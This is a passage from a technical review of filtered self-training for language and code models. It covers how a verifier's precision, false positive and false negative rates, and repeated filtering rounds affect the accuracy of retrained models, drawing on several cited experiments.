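Feng and colleagues tested p* on two tasks that differ from their theoretical setting. In the first, a transformer predicted the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix, which a computer can calculate exactly. The generator, trained on 200,000 solved examples, came within 1% of the true values on 20.2% of test matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% on 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most likely was within 1% on only 19.2%, so it often failed to identify correct answers it had produced.

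The researchers then trained new transformers from scratch on between 1 million and 10 million of the generator's answers. Their verifiers accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones, which let the researchers set p* to any value from 0.5 to 1. Without verification (p* = 0.5), the new model was less accurate than the generator even when trained on 10 million samples, 50 times the generator's own training set. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. With 10 million samples, the new model matched the generator at a p* of about 0.65.

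The generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, although Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the error rate, as the theory predicts. At a p* of 0.65, the verifier accepts 54% of wrong answers, so only about 32% of the training data is correct. The new model therefore matched its generator using data well below the 50% precision that the theorem requires. This is consistent with the theorem because matching the generator is easier than reaching near-perfect accuracy, and eigenvalues are not yes-or-no labels. A prediction that is 2% off still carries information, and errors in different directions can average out. The experiment supports using p* to rank verifiers, but it does not support the exact threshold.

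The precision of the filtered data can be far higher than the accuracy of the models trained on it. The perfect verifier accepted only answers within the 1% tolerance, but models trained on those answers were right less than half the time. One likely reason is that the filter removed every matrix the generator could not solve, so the new models had no examples of those.

The effect of training on filtered data also depends on the model's starting point. Feng and colleagues used rejection sampling to build a set of 1 million examples, this time counting answers within 2% as correct, and trained several models on it. A new model trained from scratch reached 72.1%. The generator itself fell from about 66% to 61.8%, and a separate model that started at 93% fell to 82.1%. The precision of the data was the same in every case, so a developer can't predict the result from precision alone. The generator's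 drop is especially concerning for self-training, although the paper doesn't explain why the model trained from scratch did so much better.

The second task was news summarization with Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained a generator on one eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries and trained Llama-2 on those. They measured quality with Rouge-1, the overlap in words between a generated summary and the human one. Since Rouge-1 is a graded score and doesn't label summaries right or wrong, they computed φ and ψ from the average scores of the summaries that each selector kept.

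| How the researchers chose summaries | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest Rouge-1 against the human summary | Better than the generator at every selection rate |
| Most likely text according to Llama-2, the generator | Better than the generator |
| Most likely text according to a fine-tuned Llama-3 | About the same as random selection |
| At random | Worse than the generator with equal data, nearly equal with more |

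When trained on the 12.5% of synthetic summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores, the new model outperformed one trained on all the human-written summaries. This selection method had an advantage because the final test also used Rouge-1.

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator but was not the better verifier. The summaries it chose were no more useful than random ones, and its p* was correspondingly low. This seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that models gain least from checking their own answers. However, the Llama models only measured how likely a summary's wording was, not whether the summary was accurate, and Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favored summaries that were easy for another copy of Llama-2 to learn from. The selected summaries also covered many articles that the generator had not trained on, so part of the improvement may have come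 from the new articles rather than from better summaries.

In both tasks, models trained on data filtered by verifiers with a higher p* performed better. A developer can therefore use p* to compare verifiers before training a model, but estimating p* requires a sample of outputs with known correct answers or reference summaries.

### How little correct data can suffice

Correct answers to problems that the generator never solves must come from an outside source. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Collapse* that this source can be wrong most of the time, provided that the filter on the generator's own answers makes no mistakes.

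In each round of their procedure, the model writes k answers to every problem, and the filter keeps a correct answer if there is one. An outside labeler answers the remaining problems, and only a share β of its answers needs to be correct. The labeler's answers enter the training data unfiltered, but with a small total weight, α. The developer then retrains the model on all the data gathered so far.

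Wrong outside answers do little lasting harm because of what happens after a correct one arrives. The retrained model gives that answer a reasonable probability, so it is likely to appear among the k samples in the next round. The filter then recognizes it and adds it at full weight, and does so again in later rounds, until it outweighs the earlier wrong answers. To bring the model's error rate down to ε, it is enough to run

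ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, if k is large enough. With 7,000 problems, an outside source that is right 10% of the time, and both ε and α set to 0.05, this comes to 58 rounds with 170 samples per problem in each.

The proof relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the filter has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the imperfect verifiers that developers use. The second is that, for each problem, the learner exactly reproduces the proportions of answers in its training data. Its accuracy on each training problem therefore equals the precision of the data for that problem. The learner does not average across similar problems, and the theorem does not cover new problems. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect filters and imperfect learners for later work.

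They also tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 7,000 training problems from GSM8K and a check on the final answer as the filter. The outside source was a second copy of the base model, with a fixed number of attempts per round concentrated on the problems the trained model had failed. Accuracy on test problems after five rounds was as follows:

| Training data | Test accuracy |
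|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.9% |
| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% |
| The model's own answers, filtered | 37.1% |
| Filtered answers plus outside answers, half of them wrong | 43.8% |
| Human-written solutions (one round) | 36.9% |

Training on the unfiltered data made the model worse, as Feng and colleagues found for unverified output on a different task. The best result in the table came from a dataset with lower precision than the filtered one. The additional correct answers to hard problems apparently helped more than the wrong answers hurt. The wrong answers may also have been partly useful, since a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many correct steps, as *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out. The outside answers still involved some checking, because the researchers used the answer key to control how many of them were correct.

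On MBPP, which has only 374 training tasks, adding outside answers raised the share of training tasks solved but made little difference on test tasks. Test accuracy was 32.0% with filtering alone and 31.6% when outside answers were added and half of them were wrong. Without any filter, accuracy fell from 27.4% to 19.4%.

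## Code models retrained on their own accepted programs

A lenient verifier usually accepts more programs than a strict one, including more wrong ones. If one model trains on everything a strict verifier accepts and another on everything a lenient one accepts, their training sets differ in both size and precision, and either could explain a difference between the models. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (July 2026) by training every model in a comparison on the same number of accepted programs. In some experiments they also fixed the number of programs per problem, since a strict verifier would otherwise shift the data toward easy problems, for which a model writes many correct programs.

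In each experiment, the researchers first train a base model on reference solutions. This model writes several programs for each training task, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The researchers then add a selection of the accepted programs to the reference solutions and train a fresh copy of the base model on the combined set.

### Games that launch

The first tasks come from *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 140 game descriptions in 15 families. A model has to turn each description into a complete project for the Godot game engine. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families and held out 25 tasks from four others: horror, puzzle, rhythm and shooter games.

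Their strict check starts a project in the engine without a display. It accepts the project if the engine exits normally and reports no errors reading scripts or loading files. A lenient check requires only a normal exit, which can happen even when the game's scripts contain syntax errors and never load. Of 888 projects the model wrote for the training tasks, the lenient check accepted 887 and the strict check 73.

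In each round, the model wrote eight projects per training task, and the researchers kept at most two different ones per task that passed the strict check. The clean-launch rate in the table is the share of projects for held-out tasks that passed the same check.

| Round | Accepted projects added | Training tasks they covered | Clean-launch rate | Coverage with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
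| Reference projects only | – | – | 8.8% | 84% |
| 1 | 67 | 48 of 111 | 13.6% | 88% |
| 2 | 123 | 77 of 111 | 30.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 186 | 101 of 111 | 42.2% | 100% |

To test whether the strictness of the check mattered, the researchers repeated the first round with 67 projects chosen by the lenient check, 81% of which were broken. The clean-launch rate was 8.6%, about the same as before the round, compared with 13.6% when the strict check chose the projects. The broken projects cancelled the gain even though they made up only about 30% of the combined training set, which still included the 111 reference projects. In another control, the researchers added 67 copies of reference projects, and the rate fell below that of the starting model, so more training on more examples doesn't explain the improvement.

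The gains grew each round because a better model produced usable projects for more of the training tasks. Qwen3-8B's clean-launch rate rose from 3.5% to 6.2%, then 9.3%, then 17.0%. A single round with Qwen3-4B raised its rate from 2.0% to 4.2%.

Training mostly made success more frequent on tasks that the starting model could already solve occasionally. On four held-out tasks, the starting model had no clean launch in 32 attempts, whereas the final model had between 6 and 25. In 512 more attempts per task, the starting model succeeded between 3 and 23 times on each of the four. It needed about 25 to 35 attempts to match the final model's probability of success in one attempt.

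The strict check both selected the training data and measured the result, but a bad game can pass it by launching cleanly. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by writing one project in which a few objects drift about or follow the pointer, and submitting it for all 25 held-out descriptions. It launched cleanly every time, but a language-model judge that compared the code with the descriptions found that it met none of them. The same judge approved 19 of the 25 reference projects. If the aim is a game that fits its description, the launch check can accept many false positives, and the 42.2% is weak evidence of how many of the games meet that aim.

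Some independent evidence suggests the games did improve. The researchers ran each project for up to 180 frames, with and without simulated player input, and scored whether anything in the game changed, but never used this score for filtering. The number of held-out tasks with at least one project above the passing score rose from 10 to 15 over the three rounds. The researchers avoided filtering with a judge that looks at screenshots because it was easy to mislead. Replacing plain rectangles with ready-made artwork raised that judge's art score by a factor of 1.8 without any change to the game's code, and randomly chosen artwork raised the score as much as relevant artwork.

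The experiment has 25 held-out tasks, so it can detect only large differences. Extra attempts at the same tasks don't help much because success varies mainly between tasks. The percentages in the table also come from a single three-round run.

### How accuracy depends on precision

For a finer measurement, Zhou and colleagues used the introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. After light training on reference solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first try. The researchers then added 1,300 of the model's own programs to the reference solutions. They set the precision of these programs by choosing how many had passed every test and how many had failed at least one, keeping the problems and reference solutions the same. Each gain in the table is an average over 23 training runs.

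| Precision of the added programs | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is close to proportional to precision:

gain at precision π ≈ π × gain at precision 1

The differences between the second and third columns are small enough to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues chose their analysis using 150 of the problems, and the relation also held on the 320 they added afterwards. On the games, the relation would predict a clean-launch rate of about 9.7% for the lenient check. The measured rate was 8.6%, and 25 tasks are too few to tell the two rates apart.

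In the theory of a single training round, precision has to exceed 50% for a model to learn the right yes-or-no labels. No such threshold appears here, since training on programs that were only 25% correct still raised accuracy by almost two points. The proportional relation would predict a gain at any precision above zero, even from programs that are correct less often than the model's own. The experiment didn't test this, because its lowest precision, 25%, was still slightly above the starting model's accuracy of 20.4%.

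Every training set also included the reference solutions, so the overall share of correct programs was higher than the precision in the table. A developer who trains only on the model's own programs can't assume that 25% precision would help.

A follow-up experiment rules out one simple explanation for the straight line, that each correct program adds the same amount and wrong programs have no effect. The researchers compared three altered training sets with a set of 944 correct programs, with eight training runs for each set.

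| Programs added | Accuracy relative to 944 correct programs (points) |
|---|---|
| 708 correct, with 236 of them repeated | +0.40 |
| 708 correct | −0.91 |
| 708 correct and 236 wrong | −2.17 |

Between the last two sets, adding 236 wrong programs lowered accuracy by a further 1.27 points, although it also gave the model a third more training steps. Repeating correct programs instead did not measurably lower accuracy. The straight line therefore combines a modest loss from having fewer correct programs with the harm from wrong ones. With a different amount of data or a different model, these two effects might not add up to a straight line.

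The kind of wrong program matters too. In a separate comparison using equal numbers of programs, training on those that passed all their tests raised accuracy by 5.15 points. Training on programs that passed at least half of their tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points. None of these programs counts as correct by the strict standard, so the set's precision is zero, and it would produce no gain if gains were proportional to precision. Near-misses probably contain a lot of correct code. Training on programs selected only for valid syntax left accuracy unchanged and lowered coverage with eight samples from 41.5% to 38.3%.

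The value of near-misses seems to conflict with another of the paper's results. When a filter accepted both near-misses and fully correct programs, the gain was within 0.1 points of that predicted from precision alone, as if the near-misses had added nothing. The results may differ because a set of only near-misses can include problems the model never fully solves.

These experiments count a program as correct if it passed every test, but AlphaCode's developers found that about 60% of the programs that passed the APPS tests were wrong. The rate may be lower on introductory problems, but true precision was probably below the figures in the table. If the same fraction of passing programs was wrong at every level, the relation would still be a straight line.

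The researchers also controlled how the wrong programs were spread over the problems, but real verifiers' errors aren't spread in a controlled way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two sets of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These tasks accept the same wrong solution every time, which could do more harm in training than an equal number of random errors.

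### Improvement without any filter

A gain in accuracy after self-training doesn't prove that the verifier helped. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained models on their own programs without checking whether the programs were correct. They took one program for each of about 10,000 competition problems and removed only empty answers and single-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-try accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

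The explanation lies in how the researchers sampled the programs. A language model writes a program one small piece, or token, at a time. At some points only one token is right, while at others several tokens lead to different valid solutions. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. A low temperature prevents mistakes where only one token is right, but makes the model try fewer approaches. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and, in most experiments, excluded the least likely tokens. Training on the resulting programs taught the model to avoid unlikely tokens where only one is right and to keep several options open elsewhere. No single temperature could do both, and adjusting the temperature of the model before this training moved its accuracy only between 41.3% and 43.5%.

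In an extreme test, the temperature was set so high that about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Training on these outputs still raised accuracy to 48.1%, but this result depended on excluding unlikely tokens when generating with the trained model.

These gains show that self-training can help even when the training data's precision is no higher than the base rate, which is the precision of unfiltered data. Filtering can still matter. Gemma 2 2B lost accuracy in the experiments by Amin and colleagues when it trained on its own unfiltered answers, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from programs that only had valid syntax. To measure a verifier's effect, a developer needs to compare a model trained on filtered output with one trained on an equal amount of unfiltered output from the same sampling settings.

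### What a rejected correct program costs

A verifier with a high false negative rate leaves fewer correct programs to train on. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues drew 48 programs per APPS problem and built several training sets of 944 programs each, with the same number of programs for each problem in every set. For one set, they hid three quarters of each problem's correct programs and selected only from the rest. For another, they replaced a quarter of the selected programs with wrong ones.

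| Change to the training set | Effect on accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the correct programs hidden | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
| A quarter of the places filled with wrong programs | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| A quarter of the errors budgeted, split between both kinds | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

The false positives in the last set were enough to explain its whole loss, because half of 1.58 is 0.79, close to the measured 0.87.

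Rejecting correct programs had so little effect because other correct programs for the same problem could take their place. If the researchers had not used equal numbers of programs per problem, a verifier with the same error rates could have done much more harm. Suppose it rejects each correct program independently with probability 0.75. A problem with ten correct programs loses all of them only 6% of the time (0.75^10 is 0.06), but a problem with a single correct program drops out of the training set 75% of the time. Hard problems would disappear first because they usually have few correct programs. The experiment does not show that a developer could lose whole problems with so little effect.

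### More samples for the same training set

Sampling more programs can produce correct solutions to problems the model had not solved before. Zhou and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32 but kept the training set at 900 accepted programs. The larger pool improved accuracy by 1.62 points when the test required programs to pass everything, but by only 0.31 points when it gave credit for partial success, a gain that could be chance (95% interval −0.47 to +1.17).

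The strict test with 8 samples per problem also beat the lenient test with 32, by 1.78 points. A developer with both tests is therefore better off switching to the strict one before generating four times as many samples. Both tests run the program once, so the strict one takes no extra compute per check, but it accepts fewer programs. In the first round on the game tasks, about one project in twelve passed the strict launch check, so collecting a given number of accepted projects took about twelve times as many samples as with the lenient check.

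A second round on APPS raised accuracy by another 2.6 points, measured on 150 held-out problems. The number of training problems with at least one fully correct program had meanwhile grown from 527 to 660. Zhou and colleagues ran at most three rounds, on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how long such growth can continue. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion for another domain where checking takes negligible effort.

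### The same error rates in reinforcement learning

False negatives do little harm in filtered training because a rejected program is just left out of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict is the reward, so rejecting a correct program teaches the model to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues tested this difference with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model writes a group of programs for a problem, and training makes the programs with above-average rewards for the group more likely and the others less likely. If all programs in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

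The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on 50 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with eight programs per group. One verifier accepted all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. Another accepted 75% of correct programs and no wrong ones. Both have a Youden index (TPR minus FPR) of 0.75. They did eight training runs with each of these verifiers and eight with a verifier that made no errors.

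| Verifier | Groups without a training signal | Average reward when scored without errors |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 48.8% | 0.696 |
| Accepts 25% of wrong programs | 36.7% | 0.629 |
| Rejects 25% of correct programs | 14.1% | 0.608 |

False negatives created the most training signal, but much of it was misleading. If all eight programs in a group are correct and the verifier rejects each with probability 0.25, it accepts all eight only 10% of the time (0.75^8). In nearly all other cases, the model learns to favor some correct programs over others. False positives can't occur in such a group because it contains no wrong programs.

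The difference in the number of groups without a signal appeared in all eight runs, so false positives and false negatives clearly affect GRPO differently even when the Youden index is equal. These data don't show which kind of error does more harm. The gap between the rewards of 0.629 and 0.608 is only about one standard error, if the runs are independent. On held-out problems, the model trained with false negatives did 1.90 points worse than the one trained with false positives, but the 95% interval runs from 5.08 points worse to 0.96 points better. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also leaves the question open. It compared single training runs, in which the verifier with lower precision gave less useful rewards despite a slightly higher TPR.

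### When strict tests remove useful problems

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* that a strict filter can make training data worse, whereas Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should make the filter as strict as possible. In most of Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues' experiments, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programming problems, the solutions and the tests. They then trained a different model, Command 7B, on 70,000 of the accepted solutions and 70,000 existing solutions to competition problems. The trained model usually did better when they accepted solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests than when they required 100%.

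Both groups kept the number of accepted programs equal, so the amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement. But Gureja and colleagues let the filter change which problems were in the training set, and they used model-written tests. If one of those tests has the wrong expected output, every correct solution to its problem fails. Drawing more solutions doesn't correct the test, so the problem drops out of the training set unless a wrong solution happens to pass.

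Long test suites make such losses more likely. If each test has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a suite of three tests contains at least one wrong test 14% of the time, and a suite of eight does 34% of the time. Accepting solutions that pass at least 70% of the tests would allow two failures out of eight, which would keep most of the problems with wrong tests in the training set.

The experiments fit this account. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse than requiring two. As the number of tests grew, the share of hard problems in the training set fell. To measure the effect of difficulty directly, Gureja and colleagues compared two training sets, one with 40% hard and 20% easy problems and the other with 20% hard and 40% easy. Solutions in both sets had to pass only 60% of their tests. The model trained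 on more hard problems scored 6 points higher. A language model rated the difficulty, so the labels are approximate.

Human programmers reviewed the simplest kind of model-written tests for 300 solutions, 200 that the tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected, and found many errors. They judged only 21% of the test suites both correct and complete, while 53.6% were correct but left cases out. When junior experts wrote their own tests, 49% of the rejected solutions passed them. Some of those solutions may still be wrong, since the experts' tests can also miss bugs. But the model-written tests agreed with the experts' tests at a rate barely better than chance, so they were a poor guide to correctness both when they accepted solutions and when they rejected them.

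Relaxing the threshold also failed to help when the tests were this weak. On LBPP, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, accepting solutions that passed 70% of the simplest tests lowered the trained model's score by half a point. With more thorough tests, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote after seeing a candidate solution and the earlier tests, the same change raised the score by one point. Even when solutions had to pass every test, switching from the simplest tests to the more thorough ones improved average accuracy by 3 points. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a verifier with fewer false positives produces better training data.

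The two papers agree again when the problems stay the same. Gureja and colleagues collected 41,000 problems, each with one solution that did well on the tests and one that failed almost all of them. The model trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher than the model trained on the worse ones. The comparison leaves out problems too hard for DeepSeek-V3, and the better solutions passed only 85% of their tests on average.

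In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the choice of problems mattered more than correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written for CodeContests problems.

| Solutions used for training | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
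| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

Training on failed solutions gave 5.3 points higher accuracy on LiveCodeBench than training on the same number of solutions that passed. The failed solutions came from harder problems and included DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which can contain useful steps even when the final program is wrong. A weaker model's failed attempts at its own training problems may be less instructive, so the result doesn't carry over directly to self-training.

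How much a false negative harms training depends on whether the filter accepts other correct programs for the same problem. If it does, losing one has almost no effect, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, the training set loses a problem, and usually a hard one. A developer can detect this loss by counting how many problems at each level of difficulty have at least one accepted program, since it is not apparent from the total number of accepted programs. Drawing more samples for the missing problems helps if the verifier rejects correct programs at random or the model seldom solves those problems. If a faulty test rejects every correct program, the developer has to repair the test or accept programs that fail it.

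## Repeating the filter over many rounds

The second round of filtered self-training starts with a different model from the first, so the verifier checks a different mix of outputs. To see what the filter alone does to this mix, suppose each new model produces outputs in the same proportions as the previous model's accepted outputs. In real training, models also generalize, forget and make new mistakes, so this assumption is only a starting point.

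### If each model reproduces the accepted outputs

Under this assumption, a model's accuracy after each round equals the precision of the data that the filter accepted. If the verifier's errors are fresh and its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay constant, every round multiplies the odds of a correct output by TPR/FPR. After t rounds, starting from a base rate p,

odds of a correct output = (TPR / FPR)^t · p / (1 − p)

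With a base rate of 0.2, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, each round of filtering multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by 9. Over three rounds, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, 81:4 and 729:4, and accuracy rises from 20% to 69%, 95% and 99%.

If the verifier makes the same errors in every round, the first round also raises accuracy to 69%, but later rounds change nothing. Every wrong output that passed the first check passes every later one, so 31% of the outputs remain wrong.

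Many verifiers fall between these extremes, so that, as in Iyengar's model of repeated checks, each output has its own probability, a, of passing a single check. One round multiplies an output's share of the mix by a, and then all the shares grow by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. After t rounds, an output's share is proportional to

initial share · a^t

A developer would get the same mix of outputs by sampling from the original model and keeping only those that pass t independent checks. Retraining reduces the number of samples this takes, but under the assumption it selects no better than repeated checking.

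As t grows, the outputs with the highest acceptance probability come to dominate, even if they were rare at first. This can reverse early gains, as in the following invented example. On one problem, 30% of a model's outputs are correct and pass a check with probability 0.8. Another 10% are convincing errors, which pass with probability 0.95, and the remaining 60% are obvious errors, which pass with probability 0.05.

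| Round | Convincing errors before the round | TPR | FPR | Outputs accepted | Accuracy after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 18% | 37% | 66% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% | 73% | 78% | 68% |
| 3 | 32% | 80% | 94% | 84% | 64% |
| 4 | 36% | 80% | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| 12 | 69% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 28% |

The first round more than doubles accuracy because it removes nearly all the obvious errors. Most of the wrong outputs that remain are convincing, so the FPR rises from 18% to 73%, although the verifier treats each output as before. From the third round on, the FPR is higher than the TPR, so filtering lowers accuracy. By round 12, the model is less accurate than it was before the first round.

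A developer who measured the error rates only once, before the first round, would have had no warning of this. The developer would have been reassured, because the share of accepted outputs rises in every round. Under the assumption, that share can never fall, because each round shifts the mix toward outputs that pass more often.

For accuracy to approach zero, some wrong output must pass more often than every correct one. This is the multi-round counterpart of a non-concave ROC curve that is worst at the highest scores. It could happen with a language-model judge that passes a confident wrong proof more often than a correct but unusual one. It can't happen with unit tests that always return the same verdict on the same output, because every surviving output, right or wrong, passes with probability 1. The errors these tests miss remain, but filtering doesn't increase their share after the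 first round. Any further increase would have to come from the training itself, for instance if the model learned a pattern that the accepted errors share and applied it to other problems.

### Why the error rates move

A verifier's error rates change between rounds partly because of selection. They also depend on which problems supply the training data and how capable the model has become.

Problems that a model already solves every time have little left to teach it, so further progress has to come from harder ones, where the base rate is lower and, as the human graders in the experiment by Rao and colleagues found, accepted solutions are less trustworthy. The paper's analysis shows how steeply the share of wrong solutions can rise. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and a share f of the wrong ones, and that one attempt in N passes on a given problem. Then

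1/N = p + f · (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

share of accepted solutions that are wrong = f · (N − 1) / (1 − f)

With an FPR of 2%, this share is 2% when every second attempt passes, 14% when one in eight does and 31% when one in sixteen does. (The formula applies only while 1/N is at least f, because wrong solutions alone pass at that rate.)

The effect is especially strong in the training method that Rao and colleagues studied, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the other. As the model improves, it stops producing rejected solutions to easy problems, so those problems drop out of the data and the hard ones remain. But training also raises the base rate on the remaining problems, which makes accepted solutions to them more trustworthy. Precision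 can therefore rise or fall from one round to the next.

A more capable model may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, reports that a verifier's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator gets stronger, so the FPR rises from 32% to 83%. If the TPR were 0.9 in both cases, a filter would raise accuracy from 50% to 74% with the weaker generator but only to 52% with the stronger one.

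The survey attributes these figures to *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 language models both to write answers and to check them. The models ranged from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and the problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The verifiers did not see the reference answers. For each problem and generator, the researchers selected eight answers, half of them correct where possible, so that a stronger generator's higher accuracy would not distort the comparison. Verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger generators, and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones.

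Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. According to the survey's summary of this experiment, they rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If a training run moves toward harder problems as the model improves, the verifier's TPR could therefore fall while its FPR rises.

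*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* found a similar rise in the FPR when one verifier, GPT-4o-mini, checked GSM8K answers from Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The FPRs for the three largest models did not differ measurably. The larger models made few mistakes on these easy problems, so the estimates for them rest on small samples. Some of the accepted "mistakes" may also have been correct answers that didn't match a faulty answer key.

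Both experiments compared separate models at a single point in time rather than following one model as it trained on a verifier's decisions. Such training could change a model differently from an increase in size, for better or worse. For example, it might teach the model to avoid the kinds of mistakes a verifier catches, which would raise the FPR faster than general improvement does. *Checking the Checkers* treats this drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, because the main evidence comes from verifiers that don't use a reference.

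Stronger verifiers can offset the rise but may make other errors. On difficult MATH problems, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, so at least 7% of all answers were correct but rejected. In filtered self-training, these false negatives could remove hard problems from the data.

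### Convergence to the verifier's own errors

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that repeated filtering can first improve a model and then move it toward the verifier's mistakes. The proof covers only linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. A developer estimates the weights from a small set of real examples and uses the estimate to generate synthetic examples with random noise. A verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example, and the developer estimates the weights again from the accepted ones alone. Each later round uses the latest estimate to generate new examples, which are filtered and used in the same way.

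The true weights are θ*, and the verifier has its own approximate version of them, θc. It accepts an example with inputs x and output y if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

where x·θc is the output that the verifier's weights would give, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, r controls how lenient the verifier is, and σc allows for noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias, Δ. The true weights lie within a distance r of θc, so the verifier's knowledge is imprecise but not contradictory to the truth.

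The filter moves the model toward θc even though the model has no access to the verifier's weights. Suppose that for some input the model predicts 6 and the verifier's weights give 5. The model's synthetic outputs vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts anything between 3 and 7. Far more outputs fall above 7 than below 3, so the accepted outputs average 5.72. A model fitted to a large number of them predicts 5.72, and after another round it predicts 5.53. The prediction stops moving only at 5, where the verifier rejects as many outputs above 7 as below 3.

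If the correct value is 5.8, the model's error falls from 0.2 to 0.08 in the first round, then grows to 0.27 in the second and approaches 0.8 in later rounds. The error grows because the verifier removes the values around 5.8 unevenly, even though it accepts 5.8 in every round. Someone reviewing the accepted examples might therefore find nothing wrong with any of them.

Yi and colleagues prove convergence for a procedure in which the inputs lie along fixed, mutually perpendicular directions. For some number ρ between 0 and 1, the estimate θ_k after k rounds satisfies

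E‖θ_k − θc‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θc‖² + noise

where E denotes the average over random samples. The noise term shrinks to zero if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, and the estimate then converges to θc. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where it ends.

The early gains come from reducing random error. A model fitted to a few real examples may be right on average but far off in any particular case, and the filter pulls the extreme estimates back. A simplified version with a single weight makes the trade-off explicit. Let v be the variance of the starting estimate, and suppose that every round multiplies its distance from θc by exactly ρ. The expected squared error after k rounds is then

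ρ^(2k) · v + (1 − ρ^k)² · Δ²

The first term is the remaining random error, which shrinks, and the second is the bias the model picks up from the verifier, which grows. With v = 1, Δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, the error falls from 1 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.23 in the first three rounds. It reaches its minimum of about 0.20 at rounds four and five, then rises toward 0.25. In the long run the error approaches Δ², so the final model is better than the original only if the verifier's squared error is smaller than the original model's.

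In this setting, repeated filtering helps when the verifier has more information than the model. If the verifier is unbiased, the model can improve without limit. If it is slightly biased, stopping early is worthwhile, and if it is strongly biased, the model ends up worse than it started.

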